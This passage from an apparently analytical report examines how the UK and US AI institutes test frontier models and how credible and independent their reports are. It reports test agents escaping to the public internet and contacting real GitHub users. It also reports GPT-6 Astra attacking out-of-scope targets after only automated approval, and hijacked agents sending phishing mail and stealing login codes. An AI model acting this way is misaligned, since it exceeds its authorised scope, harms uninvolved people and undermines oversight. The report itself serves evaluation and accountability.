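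The rate of ten runs in 122 is a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions. AISI could not establish when, or whether, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

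AISI disclosed the episode on 4 August, a week after the alert, with a technical report. It had first told GitHub, and the two had worked together to notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It said it planned to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carry out an independent review. In October, AISI published follow-ups on the security of its testing and on why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

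AISI promptly disclosed specific faults that outsiders would have struggled to discover, but it was generous to itself in places. It described the episode as the kind of behaviour it "exists to uncover" in a controlled evaluation, although the controls had failed to keep the agents away from the public. It also wrote that it had not been clear until then that such models needed instructions to leave the wider internet alone. Yet it had published its own finding on cheating a week before the alert, and that same month Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had disclosed a break-in by AI agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's tests.

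The public evidence on trust is mixed. Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, presented the episode as a sign of lax safeguards in the testing of agents. Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts itself. OpenAI, whose model had taken two of the actions, later gave AISI its next flagship model before release. It could have refused if it considered AISI reckless, though both companies had had similar accidents that summer and were poorly placed to criticize. The maintainers on GitHub had stronger grounds for complaint, because they had become subjects in a government experiment without agreeing to it. From their point of view, neither AISI's scientific standing nor the AI developers' consent makes that legitimate.

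### One test of GPT-6 Astra, two accounts

For OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, AISI designed a test around the kind of attack its agents had attempted in July. In a supply-chain attack, someone hides malicious code in software that other people will install from a supplier they trust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes the design. AISI gave Astra a hard hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra could not reach any real system, and other language models simulated the internet's responses to everything it did.

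Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission first. It sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, and in some of these cases it had noted this in its written reasoning. In a separate test, AISI found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

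AISI published its own account on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The cyber classifiers were off throughout. The 29.2% is more than double the rate in the system card. OpenAI had said that AISI was still running follow-up experiments, and a change in the prompts, the challenges or the way of counting could explain the difference. Each figure depends on its test set-up, so neither is a general rate for Astra.

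In its summary of the system card, OpenAI wrote that Astra was better aligned than Sol, an earlier model, and better at staying within its authorised scope. The company had rerun the last step of 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model, and its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The system card's section on AISI's test gives rates for Astra alone. A customer reading the card on the day of release would therefore have seen only OpenAI's comparison, which favoured Astra. AISI's comparison, which did not favour the new model, became available 25 days later.

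Both comparisons may be correct. A model could behave better in everyday programming and worse when it is stuck on a hacking problem with an apparent way out. But AISI's account included an unflattering comparison that the developer's had left out, even though AISI needed the company's cooperation. At least in this case, that counts against the suspicion that AISI drops awkward comparisons.

The test's weak point is its simulated environment. Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it has correctly recognised as simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI replied that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and had then attacked. A model's belief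 that nothing is real is therefore little reassurance if the belief can be wrong. AISI had isolated the test from the outside world to avoid the danger of the July runs, which left some doubt about whether the result would apply there.

### A harder network

AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. It then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This collaboration comes closer than the April test to the joint production of information that Cash, Clark and colleagues wanted. No minister took part, and the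 NCSC is a technical agency, but its job is to advise organisations on what to do.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. This time AISI had turned the internet off. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These counts are far more decisive than three in ten, but AISI disclosed that an error in the network's router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the outer machines. The range also had no security staff responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off a standard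 Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation.

The NCSC used the result to press organisations to improve their defences, such as by fixing weaknesses within hours and taking old systems offline. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team, in remarks quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The report on Zero Energy worked as a boundary object because AISI's researchers used it to study how models solve unfamiliar problems, while the NCSC used it to argue for urgency and kept the caveats.

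### What other scientists can check

Scientists outside government could not rerun the Mythos test because Anthropic had not released the model. Even when developers do release a model, the public version has its cyber filters on. AISI can have them switched off because developers treat it as a trusted partner. After sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to settle the matter by compiling all the public evidence it could find. That approach is reasonable, but its answer depends on what Anthropic and its chosen testers decided to publish.

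Other outside testers offer a partial check on AISI's results. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, also tested Astra before release. OpenAI reported that Apollo had three days and could see the model's written reasoning for two of them, but did not report how long AISI had or whether it could see the reasoning. Apollo cautioned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence, because it had little time and Astra's output so often expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo also used different tests from AISI's, so it could not confirm or correct AISI's figures.

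To judge results like these, other scientists have to rely on what they know of AISI's work in general, some of which is public. AISI released its test software, Inspect, in April 2024. The software gives a model a set of tasks supplied by a researcher, lets the model use tools and reply over several turns, and scores the outcome, sometimes using a second model. In November 2024 AISI also released dozens of ready-made tests, whose scoring anyone can check for errors. Inspect is a boundary object for researchers in different institutions, who can share the software while studying different risks, but it is of little direct use to a minister. AISI also does not always use the public software to produce its results. The Astra test, for example, ran on an internal version of a related tool, Inspect Petri.

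AISI has also sought scientific credibility in the traditional way, through peer review. In December 2025, *Science* published its persuasion study, which drew on large-scale experiments. Reviewers examined the work before it appeared, and another laboratory could recruit its own participants and try a similar experiment with publicly available models. AISI released its Mythos findings within six days of the model's announcement, far too soon for peer review. If AISI had waited for a journal, the findings would have been more credible to scientists but much less useful to anyone deciding in April how urgently to secure a network.

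The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI first published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests and was meant for a wider audience. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. The time AISI's red team needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though the team still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The department called the improvement in safeguards "huge strides", but someone worried about misuse could cite the same passage to show that no safeguard had held. The *Trends Report* makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for people who disagree about policy to use it. For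 that reason it is probably AISI's clearest boundary object between science and politics.

The report's numbers soon became outdated, however. In December, AISI estimated that the length of some hacking tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. In May, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported AISI's finding that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the faster trend. It was unclear whether the two models marked a new trend or a single jump. AISI revised its estimate in public, as a scientific body should, but any official who had planned around the December figure was relying on a number that AISI replaced within about two months.

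Institutes in other countries can examine AISI's methods more closely than most academics can. AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. In July 2025, AISI reported on a joint exercise in testing agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. If several institutes run the same test and get different results, they learn how much the results depend on details such as the prompt. The members published points of consensus and open questions in February 2026, and met in Seoul that summer to continue the work. These exercises mainly help the institutes agree on methods before anyone has to rely on the results.

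In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. This is the closest AISI has come to having its work on an unreleased model checked by others with access to it, because scientists answering to two governments examined the same models and put their names to the findings. Each developer had to give both institutes access, and both institutes had to be willing to publish.

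## The American institute's change of mandate and its tests of Chinese models

### Inside the measurement agency

The US AI Safety Institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST does not regulate companies, so developers could share unreleased models with it without showing them to an enforcement agency. Engineers had also relied on NIST's measurements for over a century, which gave outsiders a record by which to judge its credibility. But hardly any of those measurements concerned frontier models, so the institute started with trust that NIST had earned in other fields.

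According to Tom's Hardware (2025), NIST also has a commercial purpose, which is to help keep American industry competitive. This purpose caused little difficulty while the institute tested only American models, since a safer product may also be easier to sell. It became harder to ignore once the institute began comparing American models with foreign ones.

The institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, described them as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the agreements gave the institute access to models before and after release, but were memoranda that were not legally binding. Within months, the institute and its British counterpart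 jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

### The mandate of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

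The statement's list of duties mattered more than its rhetoric. CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a system. It would also act as an advocate abroad, representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. In July, President Trump's AI Action Plan added an instruction to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results.

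Much of the daily work stayed the same. NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that month that CAISI would remain within the agency and work with its other AI programmes. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test whether models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also continued its research on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert the agent from the user's task. CAISI presents its hijacking tests of Chinese models as part of research it had described publicly before the renaming.

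Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name", and credited support from both parties, industry and the public (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, instead saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's description fits most of the testing, but Carvao's fits the new duties better, because an institute that speaks for American companies abroad has a stake in how they compare with their rivals.

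### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the evaluation used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of scored tasks. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

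CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission because DeepSeek publishes their trained parameters, or weights. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the company's online service. DeepSeek therefore could not see the questions or substitute a better-behaved version during the test.

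CAISI republished many of the capability scores in December 2025, alongside scores for a newer Chinese model. The table covers four of the original seven models and gives the percentage of tasks each one solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag hacking) | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
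| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 82.2 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 77.6 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

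GPT-5 beat V3.1 on every benchmark, by more than 25 points on both hacking benchmarks and by less than one point on general knowledge. V3.1's results against the other two American models were mixed. It beat Opus 4 at mathematics and was level with it on science. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American model tested whose weights are published, on everything except hacking.

NIST wrote that one American model was on average 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's V3.1 at a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the model as GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek's list prices were lower, but according to Ticong, its models lost that advantage once CAISI counted retries and the use of tools. This result for one American model does not show that American models were cheaper in general.

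The widest gaps were in security. In CAISI's tests with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI rated R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but agents built on it were still 12 times more likely on average than those built on the American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Ticong reported that in one test the older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models.

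CAISI also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and reported that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The underlying rates were low. Ticong put V3.1's rate at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. In English, that is about twice the American rate. The difference in Chinese is much larger and matters more to anyone building a product for Chinese speakers.

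NIST's announcement was least consistent on adoption. NIST listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but also warned that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, V3.1 handled about 25% more queries in its first four weeks than the American open-weight model in the comparison had in its first month.

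### What the Secretary and the critics made of it

Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim is fair for GPT-5 at hacking and for the security results, but wrong for mathematics, where DeepSeek's V3.1 beat two of the three American models in the table. CAISI had not collected enough evidence for the second claim, because it had tested models from only one foreign company.

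The Secretary's slant also appeared in the report, which referred to Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). A reader in Hong Kong or Paris could accept every number and still suspect that CAISI had chosen what to measure with a conclusion in mind.

Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with their refusals removed, called the evaluation a political "hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he pointed out that CAISI had produced no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. He also objected that warnings about national security failed to distinguish between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights at home, which sends it nowhere. These are good points about the framing, but they do not affect the hijacking result, because a hijacked agent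 can leak its user's passwords to a criminal wherever the model is running.

Some of his other objections are factually wrong. He wrote that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but it had compared it with gpt-oss, which is open. He also criticized CAISI for a claim about cost per token, when it had actually compared the cost of reaching similar results. He was right that CAISI left out Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models, so readers could not tell whether weak safeguards were specific to DeepSeek or common among open models. He also noted that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, which is a fair complaint about legitimacy, though such a test would not change DeepSeek's score.

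Hartford's complaint about "secret benchmarks" is harder to settle. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks, and a model that has seen the answers will get a score that overstates its ability. A private benchmark avoids this problem, but outsiders have to trust whoever wrote and marked it. That trust was harder to ask for after the Commerce Secretary used the results to promote American products.

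Others readily accepted the findings. A supporter quoted by Axios said the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models. In *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, treated the evaluation as a measure of a contest that the United States was winning "for now". Neither reaction is much evidence of scientific credibility, because these readers already held the view that the results supported.

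### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI's next reports were better evidence of whether its measurements could contradict the government's message. In December 2025 it judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. That description was a little ungenerous, since Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, although the two scored the same on Cybench. Kimi also beat every American model in the comparison on one of the mathematics contests.

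The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, contradicted the earlier message about cost. CAISI found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on price and performance. V4's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI published the report without a quotation from the Secretary celebrating the results.

To estimate how far V4 was behind, CAISI adapted a method from school testing called item response theory, which works out the ability of pupils and the difficulty of exam questions together. The chance that a model solves a task is

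p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and converted θ into a points score on which 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. V4's level was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

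DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. The difference is largely due to the choice of benchmarks. V4 was ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or within five points of it on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the other three, which covered hacking, abstract puzzles and translating software between programming languages. The puzzle and translation benchmarks used private questions.

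DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to well-known tests, or the model may be weaker at the skills those three measure. Hartford's objection to secrecy also applies here, but less strongly. An outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote the private puzzles. CAISI said it had committed to the set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones V4 did badly on. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark, which makes it unlikely that a faulty set-up lowered the model's scores.

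In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2 in overall capability and with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. GPT-5.2 was released about six months before GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.6 about four months before. The four-month lag in hacking is at the short end of AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, which also covered V4 Pro.

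AISI's estimate is only a partial check, because it covers hacking and cannot confirm CAISI's eight-month figure for V4's capabilities as a whole. The two institutes also work closely together, and CAISI runs some of its tests on AISI's Inspect software, so they could share a mistake. But a university laboratory with enough computing power could download the same weights and repeat the public benchmarks, which no outsider could do for an unreleased American model. In that respect, scientists can scrutinize CAISI's work on Chinese models better than its work on American ones.

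In CAISI's security tests, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek had, and none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI added that anyone running open weights can remove a model's refusals, so these tests measure only how easy it is to misuse the model through prompts.

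Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Moonshot's next model. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the leading models did so in about half of the 41 tasks.

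The two institutes described their results as preliminary. They ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted, and Moonshot was not due to publish the weights until 27 July, four days after the report. The test set-up can also affect a score. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI had reported 21.4% six days earlier.

CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model came out, whereas its first report on DeepSeek's R1 had taken about eight months. The speed made the work more useful to anyone deciding whether to adopt a new model, and the Action Plan had ensured that at least one decision maker wanted the results. A June 2026 letter about CAISI from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation. The reports also bear on export controls, because the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips companies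 may sell to China, and both supporters and opponents of the controls can cite an eight-month capability lag. The new mandate almost certainly brought CAISI's published work more attention in Washington.

### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI still needed American developers' consent, even to measure how far a Chinese model lagged behind theirs. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 report, it ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their outer layer of safeguards, such as the filters that block hacking requests. Only the developers could arrange that, and Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public. The comparison therefore shows the gap between the models' maximum capabilities. A criminal choosing between the public versions would find a smaller gap on hacking, because the American models' filters block some hacking requests.

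On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing and research on national security (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The word "may" leaves the choice to the developer, but outsiders at least know that the option exists. The British memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no such term.

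By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The reports on DeepSeek and Kimi cover only a few of them, so outsiders had to judge its recent work mostly by its tests of American companies' Chinese competitors. The agreements also allow for classified testing, whereas the statement of June 2025 had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. Testers with access to secrets can check a model's answers about weapons against what governments know, but scientists without a security clearance cannot check the testers' results.

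All five companies with agreements are American or American-owned. They have a named contact in the government, terms they negotiated, and an institute with a duty to defend their interests abroad. The new mandate probably made CAISI more legitimate to them and to an administration that had distrusted the old institute, and it may have saved the testing programme. For DeepSeek and people elsewhere who build on its models, CAISI became the testing arm of a competitor's government. CAISI's finding that V4 was cheaper to use is a good reason to trust its measurements, but they still have no say in what it measures.

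Chris Fall, CAISI's newly appointed director, said in May that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI. In the article that quoted him, MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. These agreements set the terms on which the institute tests models, and another change of government could reopen them.

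## The end of public reports from the American institute in 2026

### A director removed and an announcement deleted

CAISI was on its second director of the spring when it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job in April after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His quick departure is well established, but the reason given for it comes from unnamed sources. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that the White House asked Burns to resign after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

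The dispute with Anthropic looks like a better explanation than a conflict of interest. A government might reasonably object to a former Anthropic employee being in charge of testing the company's models and comparing them with its rivals'. But Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, had once worked at OpenAI and was still in his post in July, so past work for a developer evidently did not rule people out in general. The White House may still have held the director to a stricter standard.

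Dismissing a director is an ordinary political sanction in Guston's model. It becomes a problem if the director's job depends on the President's relations with a company whose models the institute tests. Burns's successors could reasonably conclude that praising an Anthropic model was risky, and a scientist reading a harsh report on one would have to wonder whether that risk had influenced it.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over later in April. Under him, CAISI published its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro and, four days later, announced the new agreements. The announcement then disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they completed an executive order on AI security, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article by Amrith Ramkumar,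 republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Much of the text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers defending computer networks, but its third section creates a new way of testing frontier models. The order gave three departments 60 days to set up the testing: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

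The departments had to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how well models can hack, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

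The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, so the government could see it well before the public does. Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer could offer three days. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

CAISI does not appear in the order. The departments must consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among other officials while designing the process. The Commerce Department is not among those the NSA's director must consult before deciding that a model is covered. Yet a year earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. Some officials complained to a Wall Street Journal reporter that the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group.

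The order also does not instruct CAISI to stop publishing. Its classified process covers only hacking, and the departments may still share those assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not cover tests of biological knowledge, agent hijacking or political slant. A halt to all of CAISI's model reports would go much further than the order does.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and provides no new money. The scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers do not take part, if officials set the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short.

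### The instruction to stop publishing

Ramkumar's article, published the week after Trump signed the order, is also the original report of the publication halt. According to his unnamed sources, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but her quoted statement does not address the halt. The national security explanation is therefore based on unnamed officials and the timing.

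The same sources described a contest over who would control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted more emphasis on security, and some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over the tests themselves. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House, worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow the release of new models. The halt would have served two separate motives, keeping dangerous findings secret and controlling the testing programme.

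OpenAI took CAISI's side. It discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power, and publicly called for the institute to have more resources and responsibilities. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised CAISI's technical sophistication. This is some evidence that CAISI was credible to people who understood its work, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer a small civilian agency to security officials who might delay a release.

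That month, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Lutnick lifted the ban nearly three weeks later. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before the block, according to Transformer, though the results apparently had little influence on the decision. Developers might still hesitate to hand over their next models after this. Voluntary testing had appealed to them partly because NIST has no regulatory powers, but that is less reassuring if another part of the same department can take a model off the market.

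### Two more reports

CAISI published again in July, whatever officials had told it in June. It released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. Officials may have relaxed the halt by then or made an exception for Chinese models. Both reports found that American models were ahead, which suited the government, and neither revealed an American developer's secrets.

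The second report was less open than the first about the American models used for comparison. CAISI had named the models it compared with GLM-5.2. The Kimi K3 assessment gave only averages for leading American models and, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, did not name them. Readers therefore could not check the score of any particular American model. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the Chrome browser's code, the American models averaged 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* shows that the institutes did disclose that Carnegie Mellon University had built the benchmark and that they had switched off the American models' outer safeguards. Readers could use these details to judge the method.

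CAISI had long been less forthcoming about American models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. System cards could have filled some of the gap, but Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. Outsiders could not tell whether CAISI had found none or the developers had left its findings out.

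Between the two July reports, CAISI lost its director again. On 20 July a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that Fall was leaving after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run CAISI for the time being. A department official indicated that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Raman had reportedly spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post. In November the post was still empty, and Raman was running both CAISI and NIST.

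The Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the last one CAISI published that year. In August, according to the Associated Press, Congress began asking why the reports had suddenly stopped. The order's 60-day deadline for the new tests had passed on 1 August, so a halt meant only to give time to set them up could have ended then. But in November the Associated Press wrote that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

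Some public measurement may continue elsewhere in NIST. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 27 July 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, which will provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in select areas. If NIST publishes the grades, buyers and scientists will have a government measurement that does not depend on CAISI. But general grades would be a poor substitute for CAISI's security tests, because a model can perform well at its job and still be easy to hijack.

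### A voluntary framework kept from view

In early August, a White House official said that the departments had finished the voluntary framework on time and that talks about the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Under the order, the framework covers how developers approach the government, how they share a model, and how the two sides choose trusted partners. Very little of that would help a hacker, but a hospital or small bank that wants early access to a model for its own defence needs to know how to qualify.

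The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

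This would allow some scientific review without revealing secrets, but it would take more time and staff. These centres also work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, whose judgments they would be checking.

On 14 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent tests, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

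### CAISSI and the White House

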